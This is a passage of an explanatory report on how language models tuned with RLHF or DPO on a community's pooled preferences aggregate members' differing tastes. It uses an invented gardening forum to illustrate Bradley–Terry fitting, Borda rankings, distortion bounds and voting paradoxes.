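# Group-level and individual-level personalisation of a model trained on a community's pooled preferences

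## How a model learns from a community's judgements

A large language model writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Its developers train it first on a vast body of text and then on examples of good answers. People then compare answers the model has produced, and the developers adjust the model towards the preferred ones. This is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that developers use this method because people often find it much easier to pick the better of two answers than to write an ideal one, and because qualities like tone or politeness seldom have a single correct answer for a model to copy.

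The people who compare a model's outputs can be members of the community that will use it, such as a forum, a profession or a firm's customers. A developer can pool their comparisons into one training set and tune a model on it. The tuned model fits the group in some sense, but the group's members do not all want the same thing.

For example, in an invented gardening forum with ten members, six mildly prefer brief answers but can live with longer ones. The other four strongly prefer full answers, with the reasons and the exceptions, and get little from a two-line reply. None of them is mistaken about gardening. Gârbacea (2026) describes a similar case in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*: some users who ask about a technical concept want a concise definition, others want a detailed explanation with examples, and both are legitimate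 ideas of a helpful answer.

### Preference pairs and the Bradley–Terry formula

Preference tuning trains a model on preference pairs, each of which contains a prompt, the answer someone preferred and the answer they rejected. Liu and colleagues take an example from PRISM, a dataset in which 1,500 people from 75 countries gave feedback on answers from 21 language models. In the example, a user asks who the president of South Africa is. The rejected answer is "Jacob Zuma", a former president. The preferred answer is Cyril Ramaphosa, with advice to check a recent source.

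When one of two answers is out of date, most people would choose the other. But suppose a prompt on the gardening forum asks when to prune roses, and both answers are correct, but one is two sentences long and the other is four paragraphs. The choice then depends on which member makes it. The record doesn't show how strong the preference was, so a member who slightly prefers the short answer and a member who cannot stand the long one produce the same preference pair.

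To get from choices to scores, developers nearly always use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(a over b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r(a) is the score, or reward, of answer a, and σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Suppose the full answer on roses has a score of 2 for some member and the brief one has a score of 1. The gap is 1, and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the formula predicts that this member picks the full answer in about 73 comparisons out of 100. A gap of 0 gives 50 out of 100, and a gap of 3 gives about 95. The prediction depends only on the gap, so adding 10 to both scores doesn't change it. Comparisons therefore cannot show how satisfied a member is in absolute terms.

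Under this formula, a strong preference shows up in the data only as consistent choices. The four gardeners who want full answers will almost never choose a brief one, while the six will fairly often choose against their own leaning. But consistency is an ambiguous sign of strength, because it can also depend on how attentive a member is. Liu and colleagues describe a variant in which each annotator has a reliability β that multiplies the gap, so that the probability becomes σ(β(r(a) − r(b))). An inattentive member with β = 0.25 and a gap of 4 then has the same probability of choosing a as an attentive member with β = 1 and a gap of 1. Their choices on that pair would not show which of them has the stronger preference. Pooling many members' choices distorts strength of preference further.

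### Reward models and what developers do with them

People can compare only a small number of answers. A reward model extends their comparisons to answers nobody has seen. It takes a prompt and an answer and returns a score. Developers commonly build one from an existing language model by replacing the final layer, which produces words, with one that produces a single number.

The model is fitted by maximum likelihood. For each pair in the training set, the Bradley–Terry formula converts the model's current scores into a probability for the choice the person made. The penalty for that pair is the negative natural logarithm of this probability. If the model gave the observed choice a probability of 0.73, the penalty is about 0.31. If the person had made the other choice, which had a probability of 0.27, the penalty would be about 1.31. Confident predictions that are wrong therefore get the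 largest penalties. The training program adjusts the model's parameters in small steps to reduce the total penalty.

The simplest use of the finished reward model leaves the language model as it is. In best-of-N sampling, the system generates N answers to a prompt, scores them all and returns the one with the highest score. The more common use is to retrain the language model so that its answers earn higher scores. The developer then maximises

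(expected reward) − τ × (distance from the starting model)

with a measure of distance that statisticians call the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The number τ sets how strongly the penalty holds the model back. Developers need the brake because a reward model is only an estimate of what people like, and a language model that training pushes hard enough towards high scores will end up producing answers that exploit the errors in the estimate. Liu and colleagues mention repetitive and overly verbose answers as typical results. That is awkward for the gardening forum, where length is the very thing in dispute: a tuned model that writes at length may reflect the taste of four members, or it may reflect a fault in the scores.

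Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model on the preference pairs without a separate reward model. It raises the probability of each preferred answer relative to the rejected one, compared with a frozen copy of the starting model. The change in log-probability from that copy serves as the reward in the Bradley–Terry formula, so DPO relies on the formula's assumptions.

The most important of those assumptions for a community is that the function r depends only on the prompt and the answer, not on the person choosing. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback*, call this "preference uniformity", meaning that the probability of preferring one answer to another is the same for every user. They think it may be reasonable where the aim is to find what users have in common, as with factual accuracy and safety, but undesirable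 where tastes differ, as with style, which is what the forum's quarrel is about.

### Four things that "personalised" can mean

Zhang, Rossi and colleagues (2024) define personalisation in their survey *Personalization of Large Language Models* as fitting a system's output to "an individual user or a group of users". They divide it by how many people the output is fitted to. User-level personalisation uses one person's record, while persona-level personalisation uses what a group of similar people have in common. They also include global alignment, though only for completeness, which aims at preferences that the general public shares.

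The middle level covers both a model built for one group and a model that switches between groups, so it is too coarse for studying what happens to a single member of a community. Four arrangements therefore need separate names.

| Arrangement | Level in the survey | Data it needs | What can change the answer, apart from the prompt | Who gets the same treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic model | Global | Preference pairs from people at large | Nothing | Everybody |
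| Pooled model | Persona, with one group | Pairs from one community's members, without names | Nothing | All members, and any outsider who uses the model |
| Community-labelled model | Persona, with several groups | Pairs from several communities, each with its community's label | The label | All members of the same community |
| Member-level model | User | Pairs with a member's identifier, or a few choices from each new member | The member's past choices | Newcomers with no record |

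The same training code can produce both the generic and the pooled model. The only difference is who supplied the comparisons, and after training the pooled model has no more information about who is asking than the generic one.

Some communities cannot supply comparisons at all. Gerard and Volkova (2026), in *Density-Guided Response Optimization*, worked with eating-disorder support groups and with Russian-language forums that document a war, where asking people to label answers may be costly or ethically fraught. Their method starts from replies the community has accepted, meaning that members engaged with them and moderators did not remove them. A separate program turns each text into a point in a space where similar texts lie close together. For a given conversation, the method finds the most similar earlier conversations and measures how densely their accepted replies cluster around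 each candidate answer. The candidate in the denser region becomes the "preferred" answer in a preference pair, and the model is then trained on these pairs with DPO. Gerard and Volkova warn against treating acceptance as endorsement, since it reflects the members who are most able or willing to take part. A gardener who reads every thread but never posts or votes would have next to no influence on such a model.

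Training a community-labelled model adds the community's name to each record. In *COMPO*, Kumar, Park and colleagues (2024) collected over a million pairs from 187 subreddits, which are forums on Reddit, using members' votes in place of explicit comparisons. They put the subreddit's name before the prompt, both when they trained the model on example answers and when they tuned it with DPO. The label can be informative. For example, r/History and r/AskHistorians take similar questions, but members of r/AskHistorians expect detailed academic answers with sources. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026), a survey of attempts to represent human disagreement, cautions against reading such a label like a demographic one, because a community may reflect shared practices, norms or simply who chose to join. Kumar and colleagues discarded the identities of the people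 who posted, so two readers of r/AskHistorians with opposite tastes get the same answer from the model. Likewise, adding a label for the gardening forum would not address the split among its ten members.

Of the four models, only the member-level one can answer the same question briefly for one gardener and fully for another. Li and colleagues attach a user identifier to each preference pair. They train the model together with an embedding for each user, a short set of numbers that goes into the model alongside the prompt. In one version of their design, a known user's embedding is the sum of a part common to all users and a personal offset. A new user's embedding is only the common part.

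Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, place the difference between people in the reward instead. They write the reward for user i as a weighted sum of a few base rewards that all users share:

r_i = λ_i1 φ_1 + λ_i2 φ_2 + …

If one base reward tracked brevity and another thoroughness, a gardener from the six would have nearly equal weights on the two, and a gardener from the four would have most of the weight on thoroughness. Training finds the base rewards from the data, though, and they may not correspond to anything with a name. Because the base rewards are already in place, a newcomer only has to make enough choices to estimate the weights. Shenfeld and colleagues put that at 10 to 20 comparisons, which a program selects one by one to reduce the remaining uncertainty as much as possible. A separate reward model for each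 user would typically need thousands.

Many members will never give even 10 comparisons. Zhang and colleagues therefore suggest a mixed system that uses user-level personalisation for frequent users, persona-level personalisation for occasional users and global preferences for new users. Partial pooling, a standard statistical technique, makes a similar adjustment on a continuous scale by weighing a member's own record against the community's average.

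The survey's formal definition of the persona level requires every member of a group to hold every preference in the group's set. The gardening forum does not meet this requirement on answer length, the one matter that divides it, because six members prefer brevity and four prefer fullness. Under a strict reading, the forum's shared set would include preferences such as accuracy but none about length. A pooled model must still produce answers of some length, and whatever length it produces will not reflect a preference that all the members share. Splitting the forum into two personas would satisfy the definition, provided that someone knew which member belonged to which.

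### Win rates and judges

The most common way to compare two tuned models is to give both the same prompts and ask a judge which answer is better. The win rate is the share of comparisons that one model wins, so evenly matched models would each score 50 per cent. Shenfeld and colleagues report that, with real users, their personalised answers had a win rate of 67 per cent over the default answers of OpenAI's GPT-4o. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, this corresponds to a reward gap of about 0.7 if the gap is the same for every user and prompt, which is doubtful.

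Human judges are expensive, so many evaluations use a second language model instead. In *P-GenRM* (2026), one such judge must write a short rationale explaining the user's preference and then give a single number, 1 if the first response is better and 2 if the second is. This format can't record a tie or how much better one response is. A model judge can also have its own biases, and on the forum it would need to be told whose taste to apply.

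Suppose the ten gardeners judge by their own preferences, comparing a model that always answers briefly with one that always answers in full. The brief model wins 60 per cent of the comparisons. It would win the same share whether the four who prefer full answers were slightly disappointed by it or found it useless.

Gârbacea considers the same split, with 60 per cent of annotators preferring direct answers and 40 per cent preferring answers with careful caveats, and expects training on the averaged preferences to produce directness. In the forum, the four also care much more than the six, so the six may not prevail. The first question is therefore what a model fitted to the pooled preferences learns from such a group. The second is whether the result suits the six, the four, or nobody, as would happen if the model settled on a medium length that no member asked for. The third is how to find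 out which of these has happened. As Wu and Bodhwani point out, a system can match a population's preferences in the aggregate and still give the wrong answer to any particular user, and predicting one user's preferences well is no evidence that the system represents the rest.

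## What a model fitted to pooled preferences has learned

A pooled model gives each answer a single score, although the gardeners whose choices it learned from would score that answer differently from one another. To see what this score represents, suppose that all ten gardeners choose according to the Bradley–Terry formula and make the same number of comparisons. Suppose also that, on a typical question, the reward for the brief answer minus the reward for the full one is +1.5 for the six gardeners who like brevity and −3 for the four who prefer the full answer.

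### Averaging probabilities instead of rewards

One of the six picks the brief answer with probability σ(1.5) = 0.818, and one of the four picks it with probability σ(−3) = 0.047. The training set has no names in it, so each comparison is in effect a choice by a gardener drawn at random. The probability that this gardener picks the brief answer is the average of the members' probabilities:

P(brief) = 0.6 × 0.818 + 0.4 × 0.047 = 0.51

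The reward model fits one number here, its reward difference d. The average penalty per comparison is −0.51 ln σ(d) − 0.49 ln(1 − σ(d)), and its slope is σ(d) − 0.51. The penalty is therefore lowest when σ(d) = 0.51, which makes d about 0.04. More comparisons only make the estimate of this value more precise.

The members' average reward difference is 0.6 × 1.5 + 0.4 × (−3) = −0.3, so by that measure the full answer is better for the forum. A model that had learned the average reward would predict that the brief answer wins σ(−0.3), or 43 per cent, of comparisons. The pooled model instead scores the brief answer higher by 0.04. That difference would fit someone who hardly cares about length, but every member of the forum has a clear preference.

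The two calculations disagree because σ is not a straight line. The pooled probability is the mean of σ(d_i) over the members i, while the average reward would give σ(mean of d_i). Near zero, σ is almost straight, so averaging before or after applying it gives nearly the same result. Further out, σ flattens, so once a gardener picks the full answer 95 times in 100, a stronger preference can add at most five more picks. If the four had a difference of −10 instead of −3, the forum's average difference would fall from −0.3 to −3.1, but the fitted difference would only fall from 0.04 to −0.04.

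DPO has the same problem, even though it doesn't train a separate reward model. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) point out in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* that its derivation carries over to a mixed population only if the mean of σ(d_i) is close to σ of the mean d_i, which is a poor approximation when members differ a lot.

A model fitted to pooled preferences can favour an option no matter how strongly a minority dislikes it. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) gives the example of a population in which 70 per cent have a reward difference of +1 in favour of an option and 30 per cent have a difference of −M. The majority alone contributes 0.7 × σ(1), or 0.51, to the option's pooled probability. This is more than half, so the standard fit favours the option however large M is, while the average reward from choosing it falls without limit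 as M grows.

Aouad and colleagues also work out how much each person counts. They represent a person's tastes as a vector of weights on an answer's features. If the feature differences between compared answers follow a normal distribution, the fitted vector points in the direction of a weighted average of everyone's vectors. Each person's weight in that average is the average variance of their choices, p(1 − p), where p is their probability of picking one of the two answers. On the choice between brief and full, this variance is 0.149 for one of the six and 0.045 for one of the four, so a hesitant gardener counts more than three times as much as a decided one. The theorem averages over all pairs, so a gardener who is decided only about length loses less weight. Attentive people also choose consistently, so they too get less weight, like people who care a great deal.

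### Ranking by Borda count

With two answers, the pooled model prefers whichever wins more than half of the comparisons. With more than two, its ranking follows a voting rule known as the Borda count, as Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning*. They define the Borda count of an answer a as the average, over all the answers b in a set A, of the probability that a randomly drawn person prefers a to b:

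BC(a) = (1 / |A|) × Σ_b P(a over b)

An answer that nearly everybody prefers to nearly everything else has a count close to 1.

The proof uses the slope of the penalty again. At the best fit, no small change to the score r(a) can lower the total penalty, so the slopes from all of a's comparisons must add up to zero. This gives

Σ_b σ(r(a) − r(b)) = Σ_b P(a over b)

The left side is the number of wins the model predicts for a if a is compared once with every answer. The right side is the number of wins the members actually give it. If a comparison of a with itself counts as half a win on both sides, the left side is the same increasing function of the score for every answer, so ranking the answers by score gives the same order as ranking them by the members' wins. The theorem assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn evenly from all the answers, and a reward model flexible enough to give any answer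 any score.

An answer's count depends on which answers it is compared with, so adding a new answer can change the order of two old ones. Suppose the developer adds a third answer to the gardeners' comparisons, as long as the full one but padded with digressions. The six put it 1 below the full answer and 2.5 below the brief one. The four put it 2 below the full answer but 1 above the brief one. The full answer wins 79 per cent of comparisons with it, and the brief one wins 66 per cent. The full answer's average score against the other two is now 0.64, and the brief one's is 0.59. The pooled model therefore ranks the full answer above the brief one, although no gardener has changed their mind about the two.

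The learned ranking also depends on how often each answer appears in the comparisons. Shirali and colleagues construct a case with two equally large groups in which raising a third answer's share of the sample from 2 to 4 per cent reverses the order of the other two, even with unlimited data. To test this on real opinions, they estimated rewards for the options in 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center surveys. In 306 of the questions, a different sampling of the options would change the Borda ranking, and in 136 it would change the winner. Developers often use the model they are about to tune to generate the answers being compared, so how often that model produces each answer affects what the community appears to prefer.

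Borda count also gives people a reason to misreport their preferences, a weakness that Siththaranjan and colleagues take from voting theory. The six gardeners prefer the full answer to the padded one, but if they always picked the padded one when comparing the two, the full answer's count would drop from 0.64 to 0.42, and the brief answer would win again with 0.59.

Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the pooled ranking agrees with the average reward if people's departures from the average are independent from one answer to the next and have the same well-behaved distribution for every answer. These conditions may describe carelessness quite well, but they describe taste poorly, because a gardener who likes one full answer more than the average member does will usually like other full answers more too. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that the pooled ranking can differ from the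 ranking by average reward even when the majority sides with the average on every pair.

The paper's example is a company's chatbot that helps American students apply to college. Most of the company's customers have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which is aid for low-income students. The pooled preference is therefore to leave it out, which spares the majority a small inconvenience but may deprive the others of information they need to afford college.

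### How much average reward a pooled model can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure this loss with a ratio they call distortion. They divide the highest average utility any permitted model could give people by the average utility the tuned model gives them, and take the worst case over all populations. A distortion of 1 means no loss. They assume each person's utilities lie between 0 and 1, and that a person prefers a to b with probability σ(β(u(a) − u(b))). When β is high, people reliably choose the option with higher utility, even if the difference is small.

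The forum fits this scheme with β = 3. The four have a utility of 1 for the full answer and 0 for the brief one, and the six might have 0.5 for the brief answer and 0 for the full one. The full answer then has an average utility of 0.4 and the brief one 0.3, so a model that writes briefly has a ratio of 1.33. But the six might equally have 1 for the brief answer and 0.5 for the full one, which would lower the ratio to 1.17. The gardeners would make the same choices in both cases, because comparisons only show the gap between the two utilities.

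The worst cases are much worse. Gölz and colleagues prove that if each person contributes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β / 2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

which is about 1.7 for β = 3 and 5 for β = 10. For standard RLHF, the worst case is at least about β and at most of the order of β², provided that the tuned model may move as far from its starting point as it likes. Developers normally restrict that distance, and the worst case then grows at least exponentially with β. If the two answers in a comparison are not drawn independently of each other, there are populations for which no bound in terms of β holds at all. DPO fares the same as RLHF in this analysis.

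A method called Nash learning from human feedback does better with the same anonymous comparisons. It looks for a mix of answers that no other permitted mix would beat in more than half of the pooled comparisons, and such a mix exists even if majority preferences form a cycle. Its distortion is about β/2, close to the theoretical minimum, with or without the restriction on distance. This is a strong reason to use it when members may be very decided and the developer cannot learn more about them. But the bounds are for the worst possible population, and an ordinary community may lose much less, as the forum does.

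### What it takes to recover the average reward

No better formula could solve the forum's problem with the data it has. Suppose that on another forum all ten gardeners have a reward difference of 0.04 in favour of the brief answer. They too pick it in 51 per cent of comparisons, and for them it is the better answer on average. Anonymous comparisons of the two answers look exactly the same on both forums, so any method must make the same recommendation to both and will be wrong about one. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that such cases exist for any method that learns from comparisons alone, and Shirali and colleagues extended the result to every continuous formula for choice. A developer who wants the average reward must collect something more or make an assumption about the members. (Whether the average is the right thing to want is a separate matter.)

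Siththaranjan and colleagues offer a way to detect the problem but not to remove it. Their reward model estimates both a mean and a spread of scores for each answer. They tested it on conversations from an Anthropic dataset in which some annotators had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. The answers explained 89 per cent of the variation in scores in the helpfulness data and 77 per cent in the harmlessness data, but only 53 per cent when the two were mixed. From such a drop, a developer can infer that something missing from the record, perhaps the identity of the person choosing, is influencing the choices.

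**Comparisons by the same person.** The smallest useful addition to the data is a link showing that the same person made two comparisons. That person can otherwise remain anonymous. On the original forum, a randomly drawn gardener who judged the same pair of answers twice would pick the brief one both times with probability 0.40. On the forum where all ten agree, this probability is 0.26. Linked comparisons therefore reveal a difference between the two forums that single comparisons could not reveal.

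Shirali and colleagues train a model on linked comparisons to predict joint choices like these. They use its predictions to estimate how much the reward difference varies between people, and they add a correction for this variance to DPO. They assume that the choice formula is right and that the variance captures most of what the average leaves out. The second assumption is doubtful for the forum because its minority feels much more strongly than its majority, and the variance does not show which side feels more strongly.

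They also give an exact method, which requires every type of member to judge every pair and keeps only the pairs on which all the types agree. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a member's odds of choosing a over b are e to the power of the difference between that member's rewards for a and b. Multiplying all the members' odds gives the odds that a unanimous verdict favours a, which are e to the power of the summed differences. The sum can therefore be recovered from the unanimous verdicts, and dividing it by the number of members gives the average.

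If each of the ten gardeners counts as a type, the sum is 6 × 1.5 − 4 × 3 = −3. Unanimous verdicts for the full answer would be about 20 times as common as unanimous verdicts for the brief one, which is the correct order. But the ten would agree only about once in 31,000 rounds, and the other rounds would be wasted. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types, any loss function that trains the language model directly and is sure to find the best model for the average reward, given enough data, must discard every pair on which the types disagree. Training a reward model for each type and averaging their scores avoids this, but all of those models must be trained and stored.

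In a test with three simulated types of user, who liked long, short or medium-length text, training on the unanimous data raised a reward model's agreement with the true average from 89.6 to 93.9 per cent, and DPO's from 67.4 to 71.7 per cent. Shirali and colleagues got these data by sampling the types' choices on each pair until they agreed, so the comparison leaves out the cost of labelling, the method's main weakness.

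The Sign Estimator of Aouad and colleagues needs no new data. It assumes that for every person who likes an answer more than average by some amount, another likes it less by the same amount. Under this symmetry, two answers with equal average reward are each chosen with probability one half in the pooled data, and raising one answer's average reward raises its probability. The answer chosen more often therefore has the higher average reward, so the method fits scores that order as many pairs as possible the way people chose, regardless of how closely the scores match the frequencies of those choices. Standard training programs cannot minimise the all-or-nothing count of misordered pairs, so in practice a steep, smooth curve replaces it.

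The assumption fails on the forum, where the six lie 1.8 above the average difference and the four lie 2.7 below it. The brief answer has a majority of 51 per cent, so the Sign Estimator would also rank it higher.

Where the asymmetry is milder, the method may still help. Aouad and colleagues tested it on 200 simulated people, each based on a real person's answers to about 500 survey questions, and did not make their tastes symmetric. For each of 43,834 pairs of answers, a language model estimated how likely each simulated person was to prefer one to the other. The standard fit ordered the answers differently from the population's average on roughly 13 per cent of the pairs, and the Sign Estimator did so on less than 8 per cent. The Sign Estimator also did better than a method that used people's identities to sort them into two, three or five groups. However, these people were simulated,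 and their probabilities of preferring one answer differed by only about 10 percentage points on a typical pair. The 2026 version of *The Sign Estimator*, for the machine-learning conference ICML, adds tests on real human feedback, in which the method again made more accurate predictions than the standard fit.

**Response times.** People tend to decide faster when they prefer one option more strongly, which suggests that the time taken over a single choice can be used to measure strength of preference. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) uses the drift-diffusion model from psychology, in which a person accumulates evidence about two options until the total reaches a boundary on either side. The total fluctuates randomly but drifts towards the preferred option at a speed equal to the difference in utility. If the response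 times are ignored, the model's choice probabilities follow the Bradley–Terry formula.

Echenique and colleagues derive a function that turns each response time into a weight, so that the weighted choices average to the population's mean difference in utility. The method needs only one choice from each anonymous person, and the tastes need not be symmetric. With enough data, the distortion falls to 1. On the forum, the four would mostly choose the full answer quickly, while the six would take longer to choose the brief one, and the weights would make the quick choices count for more.

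The method assumes that the drift-diffusion model is correct and that everybody has the same boundary, meaning that they are equally cautious. Its test on real data used 98 people who chose between a smaller payment today and a larger one later. With 5,000 choices, the similarity between the estimated and true average tastes was 0.998 out of 1, against about 0.994 for the standard fit, so the standard fit left little room for improvement. Choosing between two texts is also a different task. A gardener has to read a four-paragraph answer before judging it, so a slow choice may reflect the reading. Echenique and colleagues discuss an adjustment for time spent taking in the options, but standard preference datasets for language models do not record response times, so the idea remains untested on such data.

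One can also try to learn the whole distribution of members' tastes, which determines the average. In *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025) show that choices between two answers cannot reveal this distribution if each person makes only one choice. Their proof uses a population in which half the people have one vector of tastes and the other half have its exact opposite. Each answer in a pair is then chosen 50 per cent of the time, however strong or weak those tastes are.

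Offering a third answer can help distinguish a forum divided over length from one where nobody cares about it. Suppose half of a forum's gardeners strongly prefer brief answers and half strongly prefer full ones, and each gardener chooses among one full answer and two equally good brief ones. The full answer gets about half of the choices and each brief one about a quarter. If nobody cared about length, each answer would get a third. But if gardeners compared only two of the three answers, the choices would split evenly on both forums, whichever two they compared.

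Chidambaram and colleagues use a theorem from econometrics to show that a single choice among three answers from each person is enough in general. The result requires a very large number of people, answers whose features vary enough, and rewards that are a weighted sum of those features. These conditions are harder to meet in a forum of ten than in a large customer base. The result also assumes that each recorded choice expresses a preference. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) examines the possibility that it does not. When people have to pick one of two answers, an even split can come from lasting differences between them, from ties that the forced choice hides, or from both.

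## How a pooled preference can match no member

On the gardening forum, the pooled model ranked either the brief answer or the full one first, and each is some members' favourite. When there are other answers to choose from, the top-ranked one may be nobody's first choice. Such an answer matches no member, but it may still be good. It is bad for every member only if they would all prefer the same alternative.

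### A compromise between two camps

Suppose the developer adds a medium-length answer to the gardeners' comparisons. The six who prefer the brief answer put the medium one 0.5 below it and 1 above the full answer. The four who prefer the full answer put the medium one 1 below it and 2 above the brief answer, so the medium answer is everybody's second choice. Six of the ten gardeners prefer the brief answer to the medium one, but so slightly that they often choose the medium one anyway, and it wins 58 per cent of the pooled comparisons with the brief answer. It also wins 55 per cent against the full answer, so the pooled model ranks it first.

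The model is right by average reward, since the medium answer is on average 0.5 better for the members than the brief one and 0.2 better than the full one. But this depends on both groups finding the medium answer tolerable. If it were too long to skim and too short to explain anything, the six might like it no better than the full answer, and the four might put it only 0.5 above the brief one. It would then win 36 per cent of comparisons with the brief answer and 33 per cent with the full one, and come last.

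A developer who asked members for their ideal answer length and took the average would miss this difference. If six members want 40 words and four want 400, the average is 184 words, whether or not anyone can use an answer of that length.

The pooled ranking follows the Borda count. According to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), this rule rewards answers that most people find acceptable compared with most alternatives, even if few people love them. The classic criticism is that bland answers can therefore beat distinctive ones that attract both strong support and strong opposition.

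### A majority on each feature

Suppose three other gardeners disagree about whether an answer on slugs should include the reasons for the advice, the exceptions to it and a list of products. If 1 marks a feature that a member wants and 0 marks one they don't, their ideal answers are (1,1,0), (1,0,1) and (0,1,1). Each feature has two supporters, so a majority vote on each gives (1,1,1), which is nobody's ideal.

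If members mind only the one feature they didn't ask for, (1,1,1) is a decent compromise, since it is one feature away from each member's ideal, while the members' ideals are two features away from each other. But all three features together may make the answer too long to read. Suppose each member gives an answer one point for every feature they want and subtracts three if all three are present. Then every member scores (1,1,1) at −1 and every other answer at 0 or more, so the answer that won all three votes is everybody's last choice.

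A reward model can make the same mistake if it gives each feature a fixed weight and adds up the weights of the features an answer has. Suppose the training data contain only answers with two features or fewer. For each feature, two members like it and the third is indifferent, so the fit gives all three features the same positive weight. The reward model then predicts that (1,1,1) is the best answer, and tuning pushes the language model towards it. Nobody has compared an answer with all three features to any other, so the data can't show that the prediction is wrong.

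Majorities on single features can also produce a result that most members dislike. *The Price of Majority Support* (2022) credits this paradox to the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe. Suppose two of five members want (1,1,1) and the other three want (1,0,0), (0,1,0) and (0,0,1). Three of the five want each feature, so the majorities again give (1,1,1). This time the result matches two members exactly, but the other three each lose on two of the three features. If the features matter equally to those three, they would prefer (0,0,0), the opposite decision on every feature, and would outvote the other two.

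*Condorcet Winners and Anscombes Paradox Under Weighted Binary Voting* (2025) notes that political issues seldom matter equally, and the same is true of features. A gardener who wants the reasons but not the other two features, and cares more about the reasons than about the other two combined, would still prefer (1,1,1) to (0,0,0).

With equal weights, Anscombe's paradox cannot occur if the average majority is three quarters or more. The paradox requires more than half of the members to lose on more than half of the features. More than a quarter of all the individual wishes then go unmet, so the average majority must be smaller than three quarters. In the example it is three fifths. The paradox is also impossible if every pair of members differs on less than about 41 per cent of the features, a result that *Computing the Best Policy That Survives a Vote* (2023) takes from Laffond and Lainé.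 A community that agrees on most things and disagrees on a few probably meets one of these conditions.

### Majorities that form a cycle

Majorities can contradict one another even when members judge whole answers. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, illustrate this with the Condorcet paradox. A third of the members rank three answers in the order A, B, C, another third in the order B, C, A, and the rest in the order C, A, B. Two thirds then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. No score can agree with all three majorities, because it would have to put A above B, B above C and C above A. They prove that, if there are no ties, some score agrees with every majority verdict exactly when the verdicts contain no such cycle.

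In *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) calculate the mismatch under the Bradley–Terry formula. Predicting a two-thirds majority requires a reward gap of log 2, or about 0.69. To match the data, the gaps from A to B, from B to C and from C back to A would have to total 3 log 2, or about 2.08, but for any score they must total zero. The best fit gives all three answers the same score and so predicts an even split on every pair, as it would if the members had no preferences.

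Each of the three answers is still the favourite of a third of the members, so whichever one the model gives will match somebody, but two thirds of the members would have preferred the same alternative. Many developers take a majority vote on each pair before they fit the reward model, which doesn't help here. As Halpern and colleagues explain, this makes the model rank answers by how many pairwise contests they win, and in the cycle each answer wins one. Nash learning from human feedback, which needs no single score, would give each answer a third of the time.

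Liu, Long and colleagues drew random mixes of the six possible rankings of three answers and found a cycle in about 6 per cent of them. If members' rankings are themselves random, the probability of at least one cycle approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of answers grows, even if some answers are moderately more popular than others. But members of a real community share tastes and reasons, so their rankings are not independent. A cycle may also do no harm, because there can still be a clear winner. In another of the paper's examples, three answers form a cycle but a fourth beats each of them, with majorities of 51 to 53 per cent.

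If members disagree only about length, and each likes an answer less the further it is from their ideal length, no other answer can beat the one at the median ideal length in a majority vote. At least half of the members have an ideal at or above the median, so they prefer the median answer to any shorter one, and the same reasoning applies to longer answers. When members disagree about several features, an answer that no other can beat may not exist.

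A milder mismatch can occur without a cycle. In the gardeners' pooled comparisons, the medium answer's lead over the brief one corresponds to a reward gap of 0.32, and the brief answer's lead over the full one corresponds to a gap of 0.04. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the gap between the medium and full answers should be the sum of these, 0.36, but it is actually 0.19. The pooled comparisons therefore don't fit the formula, even though each gardener follows it exactly.

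Dong and colleagues add that a reward model can only encounter a cycle among answers it represents differently. If it represents A and C identically, it must give them the same score, which removes the cycle but also loses a real preference. A finer representation restores both. In tests on ratings of jokes, rankings of sushi and judgements of chatbot answers, the total error was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail. Cycles alone cannot explain this, since a model with a finer representation can always ignore the extra detail and reproduce the coarser fit. Imperfect training may be part of the reason.

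### Many dimensions at once

An answer that is average in every respect can match nobody, because people differ in many respects. The best-known evidence concerns bodies. Daniels (1952), in *The "Average Man"?*, used a survey of 4,063 United States Air Force flying personnel. He picked ten measurements useful for designing clothes and counted a man as approximately average on one if he was within about 0.3 standard deviations of the mean. On most of the measurements, between 25 and 30 per cent of the men were approximately average.

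Daniels then applied the ten measurements one after another. Of the 4,063 men, 1,055 were of average height, and 302 of those also had an average chest. Sleeve length reduced the number to 143, the next six measurements reduced it in turn to 73, 28, 12, 6, 3 and 2, and the tenth reduced it to zero. He expected measurements chosen for cockpits or seats to give much the same result.

Daniels's counts imply that only about 6 men would have been left after five steps if the measurements had been unrelated. There were 28, because a man of average height is more likely than others to have average sleeves. Such correlations slowed the elimination but did not stop it. The developer would have to measure how strongly a community's tastes in length, tone, caveats or sources are correlated. If 30 per cent of members were near the average on each of ten unrelated tastes, about one member in 170,000 would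 be near it on all ten.

Daniels also gives an example where a poor match is harmless. A doorway built for a man of six feet one inch lets 95 per cent of the men through without stooping, although hardly any of them are exactly that tall. A doorway built for the average man would make many of them stoop. Whether a poor match matters depends on how much a member loses when the answer differs from their ideal, and in which direction it differs.

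### When an answer is worse for everybody

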